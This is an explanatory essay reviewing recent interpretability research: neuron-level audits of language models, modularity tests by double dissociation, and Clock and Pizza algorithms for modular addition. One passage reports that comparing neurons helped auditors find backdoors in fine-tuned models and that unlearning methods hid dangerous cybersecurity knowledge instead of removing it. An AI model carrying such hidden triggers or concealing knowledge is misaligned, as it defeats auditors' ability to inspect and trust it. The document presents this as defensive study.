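Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered coarser concepts. One neuron in a small network might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific kinds. This suggests that the networks didn't cope with a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated features into each one, which should have made the small versions harder to read.

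The basic toy model couldn't have shown this, because its features are independent random numbers. A network short of space can't merge them into a broader category, as it could merge a sports car and an estate car into "car". Real data contains many such categories, so toy networks trained on independent features may overstate how often networks store unrelated things together. However, the experiment used image classifiers, and language models have many more things to represent.

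### What "90% have one main job" means

Most current language models use gated neurons. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a nonlinear function to get a gate, and multiplies the gate by the other sum to get its activation. The activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron multiplies it by a fixed vector, *w*, and adds the result to the residual stream, so a positive activation adds a multiple of *w* and a negative one subtracts a multiple of *w*. Cammarata counts the two signs separately and calls each a *pole*.

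In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things. The 2023 project tested how well a written explanation predicted a neuron's activity in a much older model. The new audit tests whether the things that activate a pole belong together. Cammarata credits better tools and more modern models for the gap, and both probably helped, but the change in what was measured could also explain part of it.

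Counting poles also makes the result look cleaner than counting neurons would. If a neuron detects French text when positive and references to chess when negative, it counts as two clean poles, but removing the neuron removes both functions. Opposite features in the toy model of superposition share a dimension in the same way. If each pair lay along one neuron, every pole would have a single function. Counting poles separately makes sense because adding *w* and subtracting it affect later layers differently, but it can't rule out this kind of superposition.

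It is also hard to say what counts as "one job". Cammarata thinks that most of the remaining apparent mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to related features during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains why one neuron responds to all three, but someone who knew only that it detected "iy" would not have predicted its response to the full phrase. An explanation of how a mixture arose is therefore not always a usable description of what the neuron does now.

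Cammarata calls the essay a "working hypothesis" and notes that the percentage changes with the threshold for weak activations and with what one counts as one thing. Considering only strong activations, in smaller samples examined more closely, Cammarata found about 97% of neurons free of arbitrary mixtures.

Cammarata also has a commercial interest as an employee of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This is a reason to want replications from elsewhere, although some of the supporting evidence comes from other groups.

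### Keeping only the strongest activations

In November, Goodfire published more detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight *mixture-of-experts* model. Such a model divides the neurons of each MLP layer into groups called experts, and a small component called a router chooses a few experts for each token. The chosen experts in each layer together have 4,096 neurons. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

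If the original loss were 2 (in units of natural logarithms), it would rise by 0.058, so the typical probability given to the correct token would fall by about 6%. That is a small change on average, but it could be concentrated in a few tokens. If the whole increase fell on one token in a hundred, the probability of the correct answer on those tokens would fall by a factor of about 330. An auditor looking for rare behaviour would therefore want to know which tokens were affected.

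Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drove a given neuron and which later ones used its output. They grouped these patterns into *modes*, each a distinct role for the neuron. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that was far more important than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare additional mode for tornadoes. Tracing these connections gives better evidence of a neuron's roles than listing the texts that activate it, because two texts that look unrelated may lead to the same computation. Tigges and colleagues still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

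AI agents then experimented on the neurons and described them in words. Three tests checked whether the descriptions were accurate:

- A judge model used the description to tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations, token by token. Tigges and colleagues removed the real neuron and put in the simulated values, which undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo.
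- A model wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Even with 95% accuracy, the judge would be wrong about most of the passages it flags if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose the neuron fires in 1% of passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not it fires. Among 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900, so only 16% of its flags would be right. The simulation test is more demanding because it requires predicting how strongly the neuron fires, as well as whether it fires.

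### What a neuron writes

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, examined what a neuron contributes to the model's output when it fires, rather than which inputs make it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, fires on questions about a certain password-cracking program and on questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output, a connection that isn't obvious from the inputs. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention the name.

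Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still contribute different concepts on different inputs, because it can add its vector on some and subtract it on others, and the two can mean different things. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes neurons from different layers easier to compare than earlier work had suggested.

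Their results on facts are the most relevant to entanglement. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but the facts were still readable because those neurons generally represented related concepts. The "John" neuron helps with two unrelated facts, so suppressing it to make the model forget the program would also weaken its answer about the Gospel. A model built entirely of such neurons could be hard to separate into independent parts even if each neuron were easy to interpret.

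In the companion piece *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons by what made them fire and what they output, without training on labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

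They also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original versions. Some of the fine-tuned models had *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, and the comparison helped an auditor find them. In another case study they examined "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, here about cybersecurity. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how they hid it.

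These tests measure how useful the procedure is, and neurons pass several of them. But successful steering is only weak evidence of separation, because adding a vector can push a model towards French even if the neurons that normally write that vector also have other uses.

### One neuron, several verdicts

The studies can reach different conclusions about the same neuron without any of them being wrong. The table compares four kinds of neuron. The "John" neuron is real, the A-or-B neuron is an example from Bricken and colleagues, and the neuron for French and chess is invented. The last row describes a neuron with only one use.

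| Neuron | Does one kind of thing make it fire? | Does it write one thing at a time? | Would its removal affect only one function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John" | No | Yes | No |
| A-or-B | No | No | No |
| French when positive, chess when negative | Yes, for each pole | Yes | No |
| A neuron used only to recognise French | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 2023 audits mainly addressed the question in the first column. Cammarata revisits it with more tolerance for related meanings, and Shone and Dunlap address the second question. Only the third question matters for modularity, and it can't be answered by finding readable inputs and outputs.

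Researchers can also disagree about how much weak activations should count. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose that in every thousand tokens, such a neuron reaches 10 on one token about the Titanic and 0.5 on a hundred tokens about other things. The Titanic accounts for all its strongest activations and 80% of the sum of its squared activations, but only 17% of the plain sum and 1% of the tokens on which the neuron is active. A researcher could reasonably call this neuron almost pure or mostly impure, depending on the measure.

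Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect on later layers when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which is a reason to favour the strong activations. The ablation supports this, since the model did almost as well without the weak ones. But it removed weak activations separately for each token. A neuron that was too weak to keep on one token might be among the strongest on the next, so the result doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are unnecessary. It also doesn't limit how many jobs a neuron has across all text, since a neuron could be inactive on 99% of tokens and do ten unrelated jobs on the remaining 1%.

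### When a word has two meanings

Some of the older evidence for superposition has a simpler explanation. If a neuron fires on "bank" in texts about both lenders and rivers, a standard measure may record two unrelated concepts even though the neuron has only detected the word. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested how much this matters using 407 nouns and verbs that have at least two distinct meanings.

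They compared pairs of sentences in which the words were the same or different and the meanings were the same or different. Then they measured how similar the neurons' activity was at the word in question, and calculated the ratio

(same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

A positive ratio means a shared word produces more overlap than a shared meaning, and a ratio of 1 means the word accounts for all of the overlap. The ratio was positive in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning, which gave a ratio of 0.45. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, as one would expect if the model computes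 the meaning gradually.

It is less clear how much apparent polysemanticity this explains. Ait Hou and Hwa found that about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word. But they used only words with several meanings, so the figure doesn't apply to text in general. Their correction reclassified only 6.5% to 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons that the standard measure had flagged as polysemantic. They call this a conservative lower bound, and they don't deny that genuine superposition exists. Sparse autoencoders didn't solve the problem, since 18% to 36% of their active features didn't distinguish between a word's meanings.

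The finding supports Cammarata's argument that earlier researchers saw arbitrary mixtures where there were none, but it gives less support to the idea that functions are separate. Ait Hou and Hwa removed GPT-2 neurons that responded to "match" regardless of its meaning, and the model's predictions got worse by the same amount for both meanings. Such neurons have one describable function, but both meanings depend on it.

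They also removed neurons that strongly preferred one meaning (less than 1% of the total) and measured the change in *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. This comes close to a test for double dissociation.

| Neurons removed | Change in perplexity, first meaning | Change in perplexity, second meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Those that prefer the first meaning | +0.55 | −0.10 |
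| Those that prefer the second meaning | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Those that respond to both meanings alike | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random neurons | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The result for the second meaning looks convincing, but the result for the first doesn't, because removing random neurons changed perplexity slightly more, in the opposite direction. At best, the experiment shows half of a double dissociation in a small, old model.

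### Which texts did they use?

A neuron can look simple because the texts used to study it are simple. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what texts Goodfire used, and argues that an explanation is valuable when it predicts behaviour in situations nobody has seen. They suggest testing neurons on gibberish, strings known to make models malfunction, system prompts and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. They also suggest inventing a pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt.

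This worry has a precedent. Shone and Dunlap cite work from 2021 in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. The test in which a model wrote new texts for the neurons partly addresses the worry, because it went beyond the original collection. But the model wrote those texts to fit the existing description, so the test confirms only that texts fitting the description activate the neuron. It isn't designed to find an unexpected second function, which is what an auditor would care most about.

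In a mixture-of-experts model, the router also limits which tokens reach a neuron. If a router sends an expert only tokens from cooking texts, a neuron in that expert that fires on "stock" will seem to mean broth, even though it might fire just as strongly on "stock" in financial texts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found evidence of this effect. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, with their strongest activations on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router had sent them. In two models, inneratom-ai then grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore came from sorting the tokens.

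One could reply that the router is part of the model. If it never sends a neuron text about the stock market, it doesn't matter to the model's behaviour that the neuron would respond to such text as well as to text about broth. This is a fair defence of neurons in mixture-of-experts models, but because it depends on the router, results from those models don't automatically apply to dense models, in which every neuron processes every token. The objection is also limited, because inneratom-ai hasn't yet run the check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. It also doesn't apply to Cammarata's 90%, which comes from Qwen3-32B, a dense model.

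### Larger models use more neurons per token

The same study by inneratom-ai tested whether the sparsity result holds in other models. It covered 23 open-weight models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, of which 17 were dense and six were mixture-of-experts models. inneratom-ai allowed each model's loss to rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep for each token.

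In all four families of dense models, the share of neurons needed fell as model size increased. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. The number also rose in the other families, but by less.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
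| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The dense models also needed a larger share of their neurons than the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues reported. Part of the difference arises because the 7.8% excludes their model's shared expert, which processes every token and which they left untouched. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss.

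Explaining a model by reading descriptions of its neurons would take more than four million words for a single token, at 15 words for each of 286,000 neurons. In practice, a researcher would look only for the neurons that matter to one behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. Keeping the strongest activations is also a crude rule, because a strong activation isn't always important.

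The comparison across sizes is also somewhat biased against large models. Their loss is lower, so a 2.9% limit allows a smaller absolute increase. For example, the limit would be 0.087 for a small model with a loss of 3 and 0.058 for a large model with a loss of 2. This could account for some of the extra neurons, but it seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase.

Neither the falling share nor the rising number shows whether the neurons are entangled. If the largest Gemma 3 model consisted of 1,000 separate modules of equal size and used 215 of them for each token, it would need 21.5% of its neurons per token. A model in which every neuron served dozens of functions could need the same percentage. Telling the two apart would require a test such as double dissociation.

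## Can a network be modular when its neurons are shared?

Neuroscientists use double dissociation to study brain injuries. It requires two injuries, each of which impairs a task that the other spares.

Half of this pattern is weak evidence on its own. If an injury ruins someone's long division but not their counting, the injured area may be specific to division, or division may just be harder and fail first after any injury. A second injury that ruins counting but spares division rules out difficulty as the explanation.

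The parts don't have to be neurons, as ablation shows in the earlier example of two features rotated by 45 degrees. Suppose the features are independent quantities, *a* and *b*, each either +1 or −1. Task A is to report *a*, and task B is to report *b*. The layer's two neurons are:

neuron 1 = (*a* + *b*)/√2, neuron 2 = (*a* − *b*)/√2

The rest of the network recovers *a* by adding the two activations and *b* by subtracting them, dividing by √2 in each case. If we zero neuron 1, the reading for *a* becomes (*a* − *b*)/2. This is correct when *a* and *b* differ, but when they are equal, which is half the time, it is zero and doesn't indicate the value of *a*. The reading for *b* fails in the same cases. If we instead subtract the average of the two activations from each neuron, we delete the direction that carries *a* and leave *b* unchanged.

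| What we remove | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Neuron 2 | 75% | 75% |
| The direction of *a* | 50% (chance) | 100% |
| The direction of *b* | 100% | 50% (chance) |

### Searching for the right directions

In a real network nobody knows the right directions in advance, so Saha and colleagues search for them. They multiply a layer's activations by a matrix and divide the resulting coordinates into a block for task A, a block for task B and a residual block for everything else. They use three families of matrix, each more flexible than the last:

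- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so every block is a set of whole neurons.
- A rotation can also find modules like those in the two-neuron example.
- A bounded linear map can stretch and shear the space as well, up to a limit on how much more it stretches one direction than another.

Shearing helps when two functions use directions that aren't perpendicular. Suppose *a* lies along (1, 0) and *b* along (0.6, 0.8), so the two activations are *a* + 0.6*b* and 0.8*b*. Deleting the first coordinate destroys *a* and leaves *b* readable. Deleting the second destroys *b* but leaves *a* + 0.6*b* instead of *a*. A rotation can't fix this because rotated axes stay perpendicular, but a shear can make the two directions perpendicular first.

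For networks with well-defined tasks, the matrix is trained so that a linear readout from block A is enough to do task A, and likewise for B. This objective allows block A to contain information about task B, so separation is tested after training. The test zeroes one block at a time, transforms the activations back, runs the rest of the network and measures accuracy on both tasks. Zeroing a block is intended to reduce accuracy on its own task, and any loss on the other task is a side effect. The score is the smaller of the two intended losses minus the larger of the two side effects, or zero if that is negative. In the two-neuron example, the neurons score 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 and the directions score 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

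They applied this to recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and feed their own state back in. Each had 256 neurons and learned 11 tasks borrowed from cognitive science. The main comparison was between two tasks with no computation in common: pointing away from a stimulus, and pointing to the stronger of two stimuli. With softplus neurons, a smooth version of the ReLU, sets of neurons already scored 0.59. With tanh neurons, whose output levels off at both ends, the neurons looked thoroughly mixed:

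| Search in the tanh network | Score |
|---|---|
| Neurons chosen by how much they vary in each task | 0.00 |
| Learned permutation | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.47 |

The rise from 0.08 to 0.37 is good evidence that a search limited to neurons can miss real modules. The further rise to 0.47 is less informative because Saha and colleagues started the linear map from the finished rotation and kept whichever version caused the largest intended losses during training. This was meant to stop the linear map, which is more flexible, from doing worse than the rotation.

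In another experiment, ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a cue indicating which to report. Only the linear map worked. Rotations scored close to zero whatever the size of the blocks.

| Block removed, after a linear map | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion | 51% | 84% |
| Colour | 85% | 56% |
| Residual | 72% | 72% |

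Removing the motion block leaves accuracy at reporting motion close to the 50% expected from guessing. But removing the residual harms performance on both tasks, so these networks consist of two separable parts and a residual that both tasks need.

The same networks also show that a readable direction isn't necessarily one the network uses. An older method finds the single direction that best predicts the motion signal. That direction accounted for 77% of the signal's variance, yet deleting it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

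### What the language-model results measure

Saha and colleagues also report that grammar and meaning separate in three language models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and two smaller Pythia models. They averaged a late layer's activations over each sentence's tokens, then trained the matrix to bring paraphrases together in one block and sentences with the same grammatical template together in the other. They tested the separation by retrieval rather than ablation, checking whether a sentence's nearest neighbours were paraphrases in the first block and sentences with the same template in the second.

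Each block's score is its accuracy at its own kind of retrieval minus the other block's accuracy at the same retrieval, divided by its own accuracy. In GPT-2 XL, the grammar and meaning blocks both scored zero with permutations. They scored 0.85 and 0.48 with rotations, and 0.95 and 0.79 with linear maps. The zeros for permutations are unsurprising because the axes of the residual stream have no special status.

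The high scores show that a linear map can sort information about grammar and meaning into different coordinates, but not that GPT-2 XL uses the two separately. The ablations did establish separate use in the recurrent networks. Saha and colleagues name behavioural tests as the next step.

Shared words may also explain part of the result. The examples of one template include "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Birds communicate through songs in their throats when nesting". These share "through", "their" and "when", while paraphrases tend to share nouns and verbs. A block that tracked only function words could therefore do well on grammar. The sentences rarely have the same token in the same position, but averaging over tokens makes position matter less.

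### Modules made of weights

Two functions can also share a neuron but use different connections to and from it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, introduced learned weight masks to look for such modules. They freeze a trained network and give every weight a probability of being kept, initially 0.9. At each training step, they draw an on-off mask from these probabilities and zero the weights that are off. Then they adjust the probabilities to reduce the error on one task, with a penalty for keeping weights. After training, they keep the weights whose probability is above one half. The mask is on or off because intermediate values would rescale weights and could change what the network computes.

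This gives two tests. The first keeps only the selected weights and checks whether they are enough for the task. The second inverts the mask, removing those weights and keeping the rest. Only the inverted masks can reveal a double dissociation.

Csordás and colleagues trained an MLP to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The weights selected for addition scored 100% on addition and 0% on multiplication, while those selected for multiplication scored 100% on multiplication and 1% on addition. From results like these, they concluded that networks tend to specialise. The results from the inverted masks were much less clear. The table compares these results with those from a second MLP, which computed *a* + *b* and *c* + *d* with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The last column gives the dissociation score used for the recurrent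 networks, calculated from the average accuracies.

| Tasks | Accuracy without the first task's weights | Accuracy without the second task's weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition; multiplication | 13%; 69% | 20%; 17% | 0.03 |
| *a* + *b*; *c* + *d* | 20%; 94% | 92%; 21% | 0.71 |

Removing the multiplication weights almost destroyed addition too, partly because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights and the two operations overlapped heavily in the input and output layers. The clean separation was between two copies of addition, which the second MLP learned separately for each pair of inputs instead of reusing one adder. To check that the method could detect reuse, Csordás and colleagues edited an MLP so that its hidden layers received no information about which pair they were processing, and the masks correctly showed almost complete sharing.

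So the boundaries depended more on how the inputs and outputs were wired than on the functions. The two adders are an example of what Kumar and colleagues call a fractured representation. The network had some redundancy even for a single sum. With one sum's weights removed from only the hidden layers, and the input and output layers left whole, it still got about 90% right on both sums. A mask finds one set of weights that is enough for a task, but there may be others.

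They found a similar lack of reuse in small transformers trained on school mathematics. Masks trained on easy problems removed weights that the network needed for hard ones, even though the same rules govern both. This evidence is weaker because the penalty used to train the masks also favours any shortcut that works well enough on the easy problems.

### Separating the steps of one task

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) asked whether networks separate the steps of a single task. In one experiment, an image classifier had to pick the odd one out of four images. In the other three, one shape was inside another and touching it. A network could solve this by checking "inside" and "touching" separately, or by learning one template for the combination.

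The researchers trained a mask for each step, then used trials in which the odd image broke only one of the two conditions, "inside" or "touching". If the steps are separate, removing the "inside" weights should hurt performance more on trials that depend on "inside" than on those that depend on "touching". The language version of the experiment used BERT-Small, a transformer with four hidden layers, and rules such as "the subject is singular and the verb is singular".

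The test that kept only the selected weights found a significant difference in the expected direction for all 16 steps, across two image architectures and BERT-Small. The removal test found one for only eight steps. Both steps of a task passed the removal test in two of the eight combinations of architecture and task. One was an image classifier that checked "inside" and the number of shapes, and the other was BERT-Small matching pronouns to the nouns they refer to. Each combination had only three trained networks, so a non-significant result is weak evidence of entanglement. But some networks did seem to keep one step in a compact subnetwork and spread the other widely.

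Starting BERT-Small from weights pretrained on text made the separation more reliable. This may be because the subnetworks were smaller, which makes them easier to remove without side effects. On the task with singular subjects and verbs, the masks kept 0.3 to 3.4 million weights in networks trained from scratch and 8,500 to 840,000 in pretrained ones. Pretraining the image classifiers on unlabelled images brought no clear benefit. The language result is encouraging for larger models, which also learn from large amounts of text before any specialised training.

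### Can the search create what it finds?

BERT-Small has 12.8 million weights that a mask can switch on or off, so the number of possible subnetworks has almost four million digits. With that much choice, a search could assemble a subnetwork for a task the network never learned. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) notes that earlier researchers did this with networks whose weights were random. The same worry applies to a linear map on 256 neurons, although it has fewer adjustable numbers, about 65,000.

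The two groups ran several controls:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Lepori and colleagues: masks on untrained networks | Subnetworks for single steps exist, but removing them doesn't give the expected pattern |
| Saha and colleagues: random maps with the same amount of stretching, motion and colour task | 0.0009, against 0.261 for the learned maps |
| Saha and colleagues: learned maps with shuffled answers, same task | 0.010 |
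| Saha and colleagues: pairs of tasks that share computation | At most 0.052, even with the most favourable settings |

The keep-only test isn't enough by itself, because it can succeed even on an untrained network, which has learned nothing. The removal test is more trustworthy, although three of the ResNet50 results, including both steps of the "inside and touching" task, were no different from those of untrained networks.

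That control was also slightly too easy to pass. Lepori and colleagues tried up to 24 settings for each mask and chose the one that gave the clearest separation on validation data. They then reused the chosen settings on the untrained networks instead of searching for the best settings for those networks, which gave the trained networks an advantage beyond their training.

Shuffled answers have a different weakness. They leave the map nothing to learn, so a low score is unsurprising. The pairs of overlapping tasks are more convincing because both tasks are real and the network does them well. In one pair, the network compared two stimuli either immediately or after a delay. If the map were flexible enough to produce modules that the network doesn't have, it should have produced them for these pairs, but it didn't.

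Saha and colleagues ran their controls on recurrent networks and a vision model, but not on language models. An untrained language model would be an especially useful comparison for the retrieval results, because even an average of random word vectors preserves a lot of information about which words a sentence contains.

The score can also mislead. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) describes an experiment that ablated parts of a language model and compared the damage to comprehension and production. The paper withdraws both of the experiment's summary statistics. One depended on the arbitrary scales of the two measures. If an ablation lowers comprehension by 2 units and production by 3, production looks more affected, but halving the size of the comprehension unit makes comprehension look more affected. The other statistic reflected a term that the two measures shared. Comparing the effects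 of two different ablations on the same task avoids the problem of scale, which is another reason to require both halves of a double dissociation.

### Larger language models

Mask experiments take a lot of compute on large models. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) applied the masking technique of Lepori and colleagues to models with up to a billion parameters. About 10 million weights were enough to imitate predictions based only on the previous token, but this result comes from keeping those weights, not from removing them. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) pruned models of about 7 billion parameters for 174 datasets, but had to prune whole components because handling individual weights took too much compute.

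Other studies select parts without training a mask. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) used activations to find subnetworks for different personalities in Llama-3-8B, and reports that pruning to them lowered scores by at most 1.6% on two general benchmarks. However, the full model scored only 0.378 on one of these, a four-option test where guessing gives 0.25, so its score was already close to chance. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablations that separately impaired functions such as grammatical fluency and coherent meaning. The ablations' effects depended on the data used to train the classifier that guided them.

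Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six open-weight models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each MLP neuron by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two problems by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron. Then they selected the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and ran the model on a problem from another task, replacing those neurons' activity with their activity on the other problem in the pair.

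| Neurons replaced | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is a double dissociation between broad domains, and it holds in models far larger than those in the mask studies. The worry about flexible searches also mostly doesn't apply, because Han and colleagues ranked the neurons with a fixed formula and trained nothing. Results were similar when they zeroed the neurons, and when they selected anywhere from 0.05% to 5% of all neurons. GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else.

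However, the formula gives a score of zero to any neuron that is equally active on 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, even if the model depends on it heavily. The comparison therefore leaves out neurons that both versions use in the same way, such as those that recognise a sum, and many tasks probably share some of these neurons. The motion and colour networks had a shared part of this kind in their residual block. The result shows that the neurons that determine the answer differ between domains, but the rest of the computation could still be entangled.

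The domains are also very broad. Separating arithmetic from grammar is much easier than separating, say, dangerous chemistry from ordinary chemistry. Nearly all the methods above need someone to specify the functions first. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) instead divides activations into subspaces without task labels. The subspaces were usually interpretable and consistent, but the division was still too coarse.

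## Do algorithms found in toy networks reappear in large ones?

Modular addition is a good test case because researchers know in unusual detail how small transformers do it, and questions about hours and months, which language models also get, involve similar sums. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. For example, eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 7 + 8 = 15, and 15 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12.

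### The Clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The model soon memorised these pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it also answered the other pairs correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking. The researchers then worked out the model's algorithm from its weights.

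On a 12-hour dial, the algorithm would turn each number into an angle, at 30 degrees per hour. So 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240 degrees. The sum is 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, and 90 degrees is 3 o'clock. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle instead of the angle itself, and combines them using two identities from trigonometry:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

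sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

For 210 and 240 degrees, the first expression gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which are the cosine and sine of 90 degrees. The network then scores every candidate answer *c* by cos(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is largest, at 1, when *c* is right.

On a single circle, an answer that is slightly wrong scores almost as high as the correct one. An answer that is off by one hour on the dial still scores cos 30° = 0.87, and with 113 numbers on the circle, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. The network therefore repeats the calculation at several *frequencies* and adds up the scores. At frequency 5, for example, each hour moves the hand by 150 degrees instead of 30, so numbers that were neighbours end up far apart.

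| Hours from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.87 | −1.00 |
| Score at frequency 5 | 1.00 | −0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.87 | −1.00 |
| Sum | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −2.00 |

At frequency 1, the best wrong answer scores only 0.13 below the right one, but adding the scores across frequencies widens the gap to 1.00. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. A candidate 8 away from the right answer scored 0.998 at one of them but −0.990 at another.

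The evidence for this account is strong. The cosine formula with five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five from the output made the network much worse, while removing all the other frequencies improved it, cutting its loss by 70%. The MLP's activity mattered only along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, and deleting those made the network worse than uniform guessing. Of the 512 neurons, 433 each closely followed a single frequency. Four more networks, trained from different random weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies varied between networks.

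### The Pizza algorithm

A small change to the network can produce a different algorithm. The two identities require the network to multiply, which attention can do because it multiplies its inputs by its attention weights. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained a transformer to add modulo 59, keeping its attention weights constant. It still placed the numbers on circles, but it averaged the two numbers' points instead of adding their angles.

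On the dial, the point midway between 7 and 8 lies at 225 degrees, half of 450. The midpoint of 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies at 45 degrees, on the opposite side of the centre. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on the line through these two points. Each answer has its own two opposite slices of the dial, like slices of a pizza, and the network has to find which slices contain the midpoint. This requires only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

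The method fails when the two numbers lie opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the network can't use the midpoint to tell a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Additional frequencies help here too, because numbers that are opposite at one frequency may be close together at another. With only one circle left, the Pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. A standard transformer that used the Clock algorithm got 100% with three.

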